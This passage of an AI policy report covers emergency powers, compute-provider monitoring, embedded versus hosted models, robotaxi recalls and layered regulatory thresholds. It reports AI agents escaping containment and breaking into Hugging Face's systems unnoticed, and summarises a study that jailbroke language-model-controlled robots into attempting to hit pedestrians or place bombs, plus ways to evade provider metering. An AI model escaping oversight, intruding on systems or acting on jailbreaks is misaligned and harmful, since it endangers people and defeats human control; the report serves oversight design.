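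Requiring a judge's approval first protects better against a mistaken or political order, but it takes time. At Hugging Face, the agents went from reaching the internet to breaking into the company's systems in about three days. ARI's design fits that pace best, because officials can act within hours and must soon defend their reasons before a court. But a court may be reluctant to overrule officials who warn of disaster, so the law should require them to give the court their technical evidence. A mistaken three-day order would still do harm, but much less than a 45-day one.

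The government can use any of these powers only if it knows about the danger. Between 8 and 19 July, no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents, because OpenAI itself hadn't noticed what they were doing. A power over internal use is therefore of little value without a duty to monitor and report, or once the weights are public. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would cover modified versions and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, but it usually wouldn't bind a stranger running a downloaded copy.

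Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate talks on another version, in which companies could go to federal court to challenge a block on a release. President Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what Congress will do about AI.

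Companies also need the technical means to obey. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down. Anthropic showed in June that it could turn off a model for everybody, but not for one group of users. A regulator could require developers to practise both kinds of shutdown once a year, including on models that only their own staff can use.

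## Models in data centres and models in movable devices

Where a model runs affects which rules a government can enforce. Anthropic could cut off two models for everybody in June 2026 because its customers reached them through data centres, but nobody could do the same to a model stored on a chip inside a delivery robot that had lost its connection. The table compares a model in a data centre with a model embedded in a device, and with a robot that queries a model elsewhere.

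| Question | Model in a data centre | Embedded model | Robot that calls a remote model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The developer or a hosting company | Whoever has the device, though the maker may encrypt them | The developer or a hosting company |
| Can anyone log its use? | Yes, request by request | Only if the device keeps records and someone collects them | Requests at the data centre, movements on the robot |
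| Can anyone stop or update every copy at once? | Usually | Only on devices that are online and accept updates | The model yes, the robot's own software perhaps not |
| What if the connection fails? | Users lose the service | The device carries on | The robot relies on whatever runs on board |
| How many copies are there? | As many as the servers can run | One per device, perhaps millions | A shared model and many robots |
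| Where are they? | In known buildings | On streets, in homes, in the air | Both |
| What harm is typical? | Digital, and possibly worldwide | Physical, and close to the device | Physical, but one faulty update can affect every robot |

Ownership can matter as much as location. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all its driverless cars, so it knows what software each one runs and can update them without anyone else's permission. A company that sells 4,000 robot lawnmowers may not know where they are, and some buyers will never connect them to the internet. A buyer can also open the machine and try to copy the weights from its memory. Encryption makes this harder, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them.

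People usually notice a physical accident quickly, whereas OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face about six days after it had ended. But a fault in an embedded model can also be widespread. Unlike a bad batch of brake parts, a software fault affects every car that runs the same version. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in spring 2026 because they might not stop for flooded roads, and an estimated 100% of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

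### What a compute provider can meter and refuse

Many companies that run large models rent some of their chips from compute providers. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. Suppose a customer says it is adapting a small model but runs 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. The provider can work out that this is about 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, and ask for an explanation. It can also refuse the customer, limit the number of chips or close the account.

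A provider that only rents out chips can see how many chip-hours a customer uses, but it can rarely tell vaccine research from weapons research, and some customers encrypt their work so that the provider can't look. A company that hosts the model and sells its answers has much more information, and it can log each request, block dangerous ones and suspend accounts. A law could therefore require firms that rent out chips to report unusually large jobs, and firms that sell answers to watch for dangerous requests.

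Customers can get around the first of these duties by splitting a job between providers. If four providers each supply 250 of the 1,000 chips, none sees anything unusual, so the regulator would have to combine their records to detect the job. The duty also works poorly for a company like Google, which develops models and owns the data centres, because there is no independent provider to report on it.

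*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways of governing inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It draws on earlier proposals that compute providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. Such checks are easier for training, where a few large customers commit to long jobs, than for inference, where programs send vast numbers of small requests.

For 15 of the 20 mechanisms, Ansari finds that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but that doesn't make the mechanisms ready for enforcing a law. A log designed for billing might help an investigator, for example, but a dishonest host could alter it or lie about which model it was running. Ansari's favourable ratings assume a cooperative host and users of low to medium skill. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a host with the resources of a capable state. Anyone who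 can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it, though controls that the platform runs outside the model may survive.

The ratings are based on evidence from four vendors and largely on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was more cautious about the other two. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what a regulator could try first, but a poor basis for assuming that any particular mechanism will withstand an attack.

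Monitoring inference also intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training does, because it involves what individual people ask. A law could limit the intrusion by requiring that software screen requests, that ordinary logs be deleted after a fixed period, and that officials get a court order before reading anyone's conversations.

### Why size thresholds miss embedded models

A model that has to fit inside a machine is usually small, so compute thresholds rarely cover it. Take a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier, its training takes

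6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. It is about 1/120 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/1,200 of California's threshold for a frontier model.

Researchers have already used models of this size to control robots. OpenVLA, an open-weight model released in 2024, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Its language component is a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. Further training on 970,000 robot demonstrations took about 21,500 hours of A100 chip time. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, that added only about 10²² FLOP.

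Lowering the European threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The Commission's test for a general-purpose model also depends on what the model generates, and a model that produces only movements wouldn't meet it. A lower threshold would also cover many harmless research models.

Compute is a poor measure of how physically dangerous a robot is. A robot arm that can lift 50 kilograms can crush a hand whether its model has 7 billion parameters or 7 million. More training may make the robot safer, so a compute threshold could give its maker a reason to choose a less capable model. Governments do better to regulate the machine and what it does.

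### How vehicle rules work

Governments allow new cars onto the road in two main ways. Under type approval, used in Europe and Japan, an authority checks each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Under self-certification, used in the United States, the maker declares that the vehicle meets federal standards, and the regulator tests and investigates afterwards. Type approval can stop a bad design earlier, but it delays good ones and relies on the authority's expertise. Self-certification is quicker but relies on the regulator to find faults after people have started using the car.

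Traditional vehicle standards barely cover software that drives. A brake test measures how far a car travels once the brakes engage, but not whether it brakes at the right moment. In June 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in cars that no human will ever drive. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, such cars would still have to meet the stopping distances, while NHTSA treats when they should brake as a separate question.

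Newer rules deal with that question through a safety case, the same kind of document OpenAI proposed for training runs. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this approach doesn't depend on a single pass mark.

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi won't drive into closed freeway lanes. It would have to show that the car recognises cones, signs and flashing arrows, gives them enough priority over other hazards, and stops safely or gets help when its uncertainty is high. The evidence might include thousands of simulated lane closures, a few dozen on a test track, and drives past real roadworks with a person at the wheel. The company should also show that the simulator predicts what happens on the track, because otherwise the simulated closures are very weak evidence.

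After the car goes on sale, in-service reporting requires the company to tell the regulator about crashes and other failures, each of which tests a claim in the safety case. If a robotaxi enters a closed lane, at least one of the claims above is wrong. The company may then have to recall the vehicles, which for a software fault usually means installing a new version.

#### The United Nations rules

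On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two versions of the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, described in Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), comes under a different agreement, which includes the United States.

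The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Makers must have an audited process for managing safety throughout the system's life, prove that their testing tools are credible, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use. Each vehicle must have a recorder for safety-related data. The drafts rely more on management, the safety case and reporting than on fixed tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

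This approach suits software that changes every few weeks, because a fixed test would soon be out of date or too easy to prepare for. But it leaves much to auditors' discretion. "Competent" could mean an average driver or a very careful one, and two authorities might accept different evidence. A guidance document should reduce such differences, but its drafters were still revising it in September, and a vote is expected in March 2027.

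The suppliers' association CLEPA, in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), objects that storing too much data would raise costs and complicate vehicle design. This objection is reasonable for continuous video from every journey, but much weaker for data from the minutes around a crash or an emergency stop, which investigators need and which takes up little space.

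Neither version was binding at the start of December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do, though UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The global technical regulation becomes law in the United States only if NHTSA writes its own rule, which Covington calls a lengthy and uncertain process.

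In October, the European Commission proposed additions that include an emergency recovery plan for failures affecting a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such a plan would be useful because the channel that delivers a repair to thousands of cars could also deliver a faulty or malicious update to all of them.

#### American practice

The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. Makers must comply with standards written for cars with drivers or seek an exemption. Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has no manual controls, applied for exemption from parts of eight standards so that it could charge for rides. Covington reported in June that NHTSA hadn't yet decided. Any exemption NHTSA grants will limit the number of vehicles and how long they can operate.

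In the same month NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary programme wouldn't cover enough. The agency had already announced in March that it would issue new safety guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists safety cases and driving through work zones among its possible chapters.

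Federal oversight therefore depends mainly on incident reports, which NHTSA requires from dozens of companies. These reports have some effect. In May the agency opened an investigation of Avride, another developer of automated driving, after reviewing reports and footage of crashes in Texas. NHTSA has asked to keep collecting the reports for three more years, with lighter requirements. States can also decide which driverless cars may operate on their roads, and in 2026 California used that power against Waymo faster than any federal standard could have.

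### Waymo's freeway recall

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in the Phoenix area drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone on a freeway. Waymo cars did the same five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. By then the company had stopped taking passengers on freeways.

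Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The company began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall record. That was 66 days after the first incident.

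Developing and checking the software took the time, not installing it. After the flooded-road incident on 20 April, Waymo gave every affected car an interim update the same day. That update only added restrictions for bad weather and changed the maps. Teaching cars to recognise every arrangement of cones is much harder than telling them to avoid certain roads, and engineers also have to check that the new version hasn't made something else worse.

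Waymo resumed freeway trips in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV said in a statement that the new incidents had happened after Waymo took corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too.

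On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

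An earlier recall may have failed in the same way. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they could start moving again while a school bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car already had the software update. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it.

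Regulators have usually judged a recall by the share of vehicles repaired. By that measure, Waymo's school-bus recall was 100% complete on the day the company filed it. For software, regulators also need to know how often the fault recurs when cars encounter the same situation. If updated cars passed 300 freeway closures without entering one, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 1,000 closures a month could still enter ten of them, so the regulator might reasonably want several thousand successful encounters, most of them in simulation or with a person at the wheel.

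The DMV's order was well designed. It removed the cars from the roads where they had failed, let them keep driving on ordinary streets and made Waymo responsible for proving it had solved the problem. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers do. Even if that is right, an average over all journeys is weak evidence about the danger to people repairing a freeway.

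### Drones and general-purpose robots

Aviation regulators mostly classify drones by how much damage they could do. In the EU's "open" category, a person can fly a drone without individual permission if it weighs less than 25 kilograms, stays within 120 metres of the ground and remains in sight. Further limits depend on the drone's weight and how close it flies to people. Riskier flights need authorisation, and the riskiest need certification similar to that for a crewed aircraft. Weight is a sensible criterion because, at the same speed, a 25-kilogram drone hits with 100 times the energy of a 250-gram one.

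These rules don't depend on what model the drone carries, so they won't go out of date when models improve. But the requirement to keep the drone in sight assumes that a person can take over. A drone that navigates by itself far from its operator therefore needs evidence about its software, much as a robotaxi does. Unlike a car, it can't simply stop if it loses its connection or its model fails, so it also needs a simple backup system and enough battery to land somewhere safe.

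Ground robots in Europe come under machinery law. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires makers to assess a machine's risks before they sell it. An outside body must also assess some safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. Makers may dispute whether this term covers a model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products apply from 2 August 2028, eight months after those for stand-alone systems, as Pala (2026) reports. For cars and aircraft, the Act mainly works through existing vehicle and aviation law.

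Product law is hard to apply to a general-purpose robot because a risk assessment starts from the machine's intended use. A robot that welds car doors has one task and works behind a fence. A household robot that obeys spoken instructions might carry laundry, hot soup or a baby, and its maker can't test every combination of task, room and person. Limiting what the robot's body can do, whatever the instruction, would be more practical. For example, rules could cap its speed and force near people and require a stop button that works without the model.

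Research on robots controlled by language models supports such limits. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used one language model to write deceptive instructions for another that controlled a robot. A separate program checked that the robot could carry out the resulting commands. They got a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog to attempt harmful tasks such as hitting pedestrians or finding a place for a bomb. The method eventually succeeded on every harmful task they tried.

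The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be harder to deceive. But a model that refuses dangerous requests may still cause an accident, because the danger often depends on where the robot is. The instruction "move forward two metres" is harmless in a corridor but dangerous at the top of a staircase. Evaluators therefore have to test the model inside the robot, with its sensors and in realistic surroundings, and should give little weight to good scores on conversational tests.

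### Robots that call a remote model

A robot can also send its camera images to a data centre and receive instructions from a much larger model than it could carry. The model's provider can then log every request and correct or withdraw the model. Sending data back and forth also creates a delay. During a half-second delay, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 75 centimetres, and a car at 30 metres a second travels 15 metres.

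Designers therefore have good reason to divide the work. The remote model can plan a route or decide which cupboard to open, while a small model or ordinary program on the device avoids collisions and keeps it balanced. Regulators should require this division wherever a delayed response could injure someone, and should test it by cutting the connection at difficult moments.

A robot that stops when it loses its connection can create a new danger if it is on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance. CBS News reports that Waymo robotaxis shut down during a San Francisco power cut. The maker should have to show where the machine will stop, how it will get out of the way and who will collect it if it can't move.

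The arrangement also divides responsibility between the model's provider and the robot's maker. The provider may replace the remote model overnight with one that scores better on average but handles a particular kitchen task worse, and the maker may not know until something breaks. A contract or a rule could require the provider to keep the old version available while the maker tests the new one. If a regulator orders the provider to withdraw the old version immediately, every robot that relies on it will need its backup system at once. Officials who can issue such orders should know beforehand which machines depend on the model.

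### Capable models on small hardware

The comparison so far assumes that the most capable models need data centres. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that cheap models will come close to the best ones. By their figures, better chips and algorithms give everyone about 3.9 times as much effective compute for the same money each year. The leading companies also increase their spending about 3.6-fold a year, so they pull ahead at first. But each increase in compute reduces a model's loss by less than the one before, so their advantage eventually shrinks. By the paper's formula, the gap is largest about 3.3 years after the smaller budget was enough for a leading model. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

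The gap should close faster for people who only want to run a model, since the price of a given level of performance had been falling at least ninefold a year. But the argument is about predicting a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains. Their comparison of models by size was also inconclusive. Small differences in loss may still matter a lot when one system competes with another, as when one attacks a computer network and the other defends it.

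The size of model that fits on a device depends first on the device's memory. Developers can often store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, with a modest loss of quality. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots released in August 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, uses up to 130 watts and cost $3,499 as a developer kit. Its speed is limited because it has to read every active parameter once to produce one token for one user, and it can read about 273 gigabytes from memory each second.

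| Model | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Fits on the device? | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.5 GB | Yes | 78 |
| 200 billion, all active | 100 GB | Yes | 2.7 |
| 200 billion, 10 billion active | 100 GB | Yes | 55 |
| 1 trillion, 49 billion active | 500 GB | No | – |

The last row has the dimensions of Mistral Large 4, so the largest open-weight models still don't fit. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on a single gaming card matched what the leading models could do six to twelve months earlier. If that is still roughly true, a dangerous ability that appears in a data centre this winter could be on desktop computers by next winter, and in robots soon afterwards.

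Data centres would keep a large advantage in speed and in how many agents they can run at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. At 55 tokens a second, the robot computer would need about 15 days to generate that many, even if its model were good enough. The real difference in time is probably smaller, because some of those tokens were input, which a device processes faster. An attacker who wanted to run a thousand agents at once would still need about a thousand such devices or a data centre, so metering by compute providers can continue to limit large attacks.

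It does much less about a patient person who wants help with a biological weapon. One slow machine is enough for that, and nobody else can read its logs. Ansari's ratings don't cover local hardware, and Ansari accepts that controls run by a platform lose their effectiveness there. Ansari suggests that controls built into chips could sometimes replace controls on inference, but they would have to be built in before the chips were sold. For this harm, once a capable enough model's weights are public, it no longer matters whether the model runs in a data centre or on a device, and the developer's decisions about training data and release become the last dependable controls.

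## Combining several targets and keeping them current

No single target covers both a frontier model in a data centre and a small model that copies its abilities on a desktop computer. A regulator can instead layer several targets, using a simple check to decide which models need a more demanding one.

### What each layer adds

A layered regime usually uses training compute as the first trigger, because a developer can easily estimate it before training. Tests come next, and their results determine what the developer must do about training, release or use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. In a layered regime, the trigger only has to be measurable, because the tests assess the danger itself.

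A compute threshold identifies large training runs early but doesn't distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones of the same size. Tests can distinguish them, though only under conditions the testers thought of. Incident reports reveal some of the faults that appear only in use. Small models fall below the threshold and are never tested, so the regulator also needs the power to designate capable ones, along with rules on uses and machines that apply regardless of the model involved.

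Heim and Koessler think the EU's AI Act mostly follows this order, but they are concerned that it appears to require providers of every model above 10²⁵ FLOP to reduce risks and secure the model, regardless of test results. They want the EU's code of practice to make those measures depend on the results.

Some duties need to apply before a model is tested, because a thief can steal it during training and an agent can escape. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) therefore proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run, protect the run and the weights, report how they use large data centres, and submit the model for testing before release. Each duty could become stricter as the risks grow. For example, notification might become a risk assessment and eventually prior approval. Belfield assumes that only the largest companies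 will be able to afford frontier training, and concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the plan.

A dishonest developer could choose not to notify anyone. Belfield describes one possible check, in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditors learn nothing about the content of the work. The EU has no such check. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports on an open letter in which campaigners and researchers argue that the Act's heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures and test results.

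The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all 36 only tested models, and each evaluation took four people six weeks, they could finish at most 78 evaluations a year. That might be enough to test each model above the line once, but not to retest models after every update.

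Released models need new tests because extra computation at inference can make them more capable. But Ansari found that every existing threshold regime is triggered by training compute and that none imposes a duty based on inference, so these regimes don't require such a model to go back to the regulator.

### Three models in one regime

Suppose a regulator sets up this regime:

1. Developers report any general-purpose model that they expect to train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and keep it in a sealed environment during training and testing.
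2. The regulator gives each reported model 100 long hacking tasks.
3. If the model completes more than 20, the developer must protect the weights against theft, release the model in stages and watch for customers who try to copy it.
4. Robots and other machines must pass physical safety tests, whatever model controls them.

A large developer trains a frontier model with a trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³), or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model completes 60 of the hacking tasks.

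Another firm distils this model. It downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which someone else trained with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then buys 100 billion tokens of the frontier model's answers for $1 million, at an assumed $10 per million tokens, and trains the small model on them. Generating the answers takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the extra training takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Including the original training, the total is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The distilled model could complete 35 of the hacking tasks if someone tested it on them.

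The last model controls a warehouse robot. It has 500 million parameters, and its developer trained it on 200 billion tokens of sensor readings and movements, using 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The loaded robot weighs 400 kilograms and travels at 2 metres a second. It takes a quarter of a second to react, then slows by 1 metre a second every second, so it needs 2.5 metres to stop. If a worker steps out 2 metres ahead, the robot is still moving at 1 metre a second when it hits them.

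| Layer | Frontier model | Distilled model | Robot's control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Caught, at 30 times the line | Missed, at a fifth of the line | Missed, at about 1/17,000 of the line |
| Hacking test | Over the limit, with 60 tasks | Not tested | Not tested |
| Duties after the test | Secure weights, staged release, watch for copying | None | None |
| Machine rules | Do not apply | Do not apply | Caught, because the robot can't stop in time |

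The inspector could approve the robot with a limit of 1.5 metres a second near shelves, a speed at which it stops in 1.5 metres, and no other layer would have helped.

#### Catching the distilled model

Lowering the compute line to 10²⁴ FLOP probably wouldn't solve the problem of the distilled model. The developer of the open-weight original would have to report it, but the hacking test would find little, because the model gained its hacking ability later, when another firm trained it on the frontier model's answers. That firm used only 12% as much compute as the original training. Under the EU's rule for modified models, it would become a provider only if it used more than a third.

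Oddly, the European rule would also make the firm a provider if it couldn't find out the original model's compute. The cutoff would then be only a third of 10²³ FLOP, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes, and the firm used 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Even as a provider, it would have no duty to test for hacking.

A clause on distillation would help only if the rest of the law applied to the firm, which has spent about $1 million. New York's original act had such a clause, but it also had a $100 million spending floor. ARI would likewise cover only companies that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

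Adding spot checks below the line would work better. Suppose developers release 400 general-purpose models a year that used between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. At the prices in the earlier biology example, short questions cost $1,000 per model and long automated tasks cost $50,000, so running both on every model would cost $20.4 million. If the regulator gave all 400 the short questions and only the 40 that scored highest the long tasks, the cost would fall to $2.4 million. This could miss a model that answers questions badly but works well as an agent, so the regulator should choose some of the 40 at random.

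A spot check would catch the distilled model, but perhaps only after the firm had published its weights. The frontier developer could act sooner, since a single customer who buys $1 million of answers about hacking is easy to notice, though the same purchase is much harder to spot when it is split among a thousand accounts.

#### Removing a layer

Without the compute trigger, the regulator would first hear of the frontier model when it was finished, and the developer would have no duty to seal it off during training. Without the tests, the regulator would have to treat every model above the compute threshold alike. Suppose 60 models a year cross the threshold and 12 of them exceed the hacking limit. The regulator would either impose strict duties on 48 models that don't need them or leave 12 dangerous ones without any.

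### Who can move the line

Any numerical threshold in such a regime will become outdated as algorithms and chips improve. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds, including the 10²⁵ one, and to add benchmarks when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without new legislation, through a delegated act that the European Parliament or the member states can block. But the article sets no date for a review, so the Commission largely decides when a change is necessary.

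Designation is quicker when one model is the problem, and the European Commission may also revise the criteria for it. LexisNexis reports that in 2026 the Commission set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, perhaps temporarily, while it prioritised its review of the threshold. That order is unfortunate because, if the Commission raises the threshold, more capable models will fall below it and only designation can bring them back into scope.

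The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models is also new. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the experts took up their posts in June 2026. They have since contributed questions to the requests the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. In late November they were still working out the scope of their first projects.

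California's law requires an annual review of its definitions. The state's Department of Technology recommends changes, and the legislature has to pass them. Maldonado considers this weaker than the EU's power to amend. However, a fixed date guarantees a review, whereas the European Commission can postpone one indefinitely. The best arrangement would combine a yearly deadline with an agency that can change the definitions itself.

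#### Definitions based on capability

Like Maldonado, ARI wants a capability-based definition that is kept up to date with help from a federal technical body, but it would adopt one more slowly. It would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, have the regulator review that number on a fixed cycle, and switch to capabilities once a workable definition existed.

ARI's order is safer. A capability-based definition could cover the distilled model in the example, but nobody can apply it with confidence until someone has trained and tested the model. Even a good such definition should therefore supplement the compute trigger, which works before training starts.

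*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of California's vetoed bill SB 1047. The May 2024 version combined compute with expected performance. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match what 10²⁶ operations achieved in 2024. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the second test would have covered models trained with as little as about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by 2026. It might still have missed a distilled model, because it based expected performance on the compute used in training.

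After complaints from industry, legislators replaced the performance test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which a model had to exceed as well as the compute threshold. The change reduced the risk of covering too many models but increased the risk of missing capable ones as training became cheaper. Starting in 2027, an agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, even though falling prices would have let developers buy more computation for that sum.

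### Statute or regulation

Whether a number belongs in a statute or in an agency's regulation depends on how soon it will need to change. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while an agency has more technical expertise and can usually act faster.

An American agency isn't necessarily fast, though. It must normally publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them, and wait 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. The process lasts from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules can add several more months. If setting a new threshold took 18 months and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, models would need about a fifth as much compute for the same performance by the time the threshold took effect. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as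 the Commerce Department did with the waiting period for its October 2023 rule on chip exports to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline in the statute.

The courts are a further obstacle. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The institute gives the example of small electric motors, which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as those of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The department won under the old doctrine, but today the court would decide for itself which definition fitted the statute better. A company could challenge an agency's definition of "frontier" in much the same way.

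Congress can avoid most of this trouble by stating plainly that an agency may define a frontier model and update the definition. The permission should cover the choice of measure, because an agency that may change only the number of operations will be left with an outdated definition if compute stops being a useful guide. A very broad permission is risky, because the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies settle questions of great economic importance without clear instructions. The statute should therefore name the harms and the agency, and let the agency set the measure and the threshold by regulation.

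The institute also describes a way for models to leave the regime. American law treats a chemical as "new" until it appears on a list of known substances, and a new one needs a licence. A regulator could likewise treat a model as frontier only until officials understand its abilities and risks. This would stop the covered group from filling up with old models. But understanding a model doesn't make it safe, so one that is known to help with biological weapons should stay covered.

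### Principles or detailed rules

Regulators also have to decide how specific to make the duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with a rule that prescribes a particular testing protocol. Rules are clearer than principles, and easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the letter of the requirement rather than its purpose. Principles adapt better, but developers can't be sure what will satisfy them.

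Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties supervise developers closely, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and adding more rules over time. They base this advice on the assumptions that safety practices are immature, that developers know most about how to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules.

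Most of the assumptions still look right after the incidents of 2026. But the advice depends on close supervision, and a unit of 36 people can't closely supervise dozens of companies. If the unit has too few staff, a principle in effect lets each company decide what is safe. The assumption about uncertainty also fits OpenAI better than the small firm in the example, which may not employ a lawyer.

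The right mix of principles and precise rules depends on the duty. For now, a principle suits scoring during reinforcement learning, while the definition of a containment breach and the deadline for reporting it should be precise rules.

ARI's plan shows how principles could become rules. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and the government would set minimum standards for these frameworks, drawing on companies' practices and independent research. Examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually help with the first check, but only the government could do the second.

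ARI would also forbid the regulator to lower the level of safety from one review to the next, though the regulator could change the technical means of achieving it. This protects the standards from lobbying, but it could also make an excessive standard hard to correct, since opponents of any change could say that the change reduced safety. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which gives legislators at least one chance to undo a mistake.

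### Signs that a target has gone wrong

If developers are avoiding a compute threshold, models will cluster just below it. A regulator can look for this by counting models in bands, each covering a doubling of compute. Fewer developers can afford each larger band, so without avoidance the counts should fall gradually. If the counts are 45, 40, 10 and 9, with the threshold between the second and third bands, developers are probably staying below it deliberately. Lowering the threshold may only move the cluster, whereas spot checks on models below it reduce the benefit of avoiding it.

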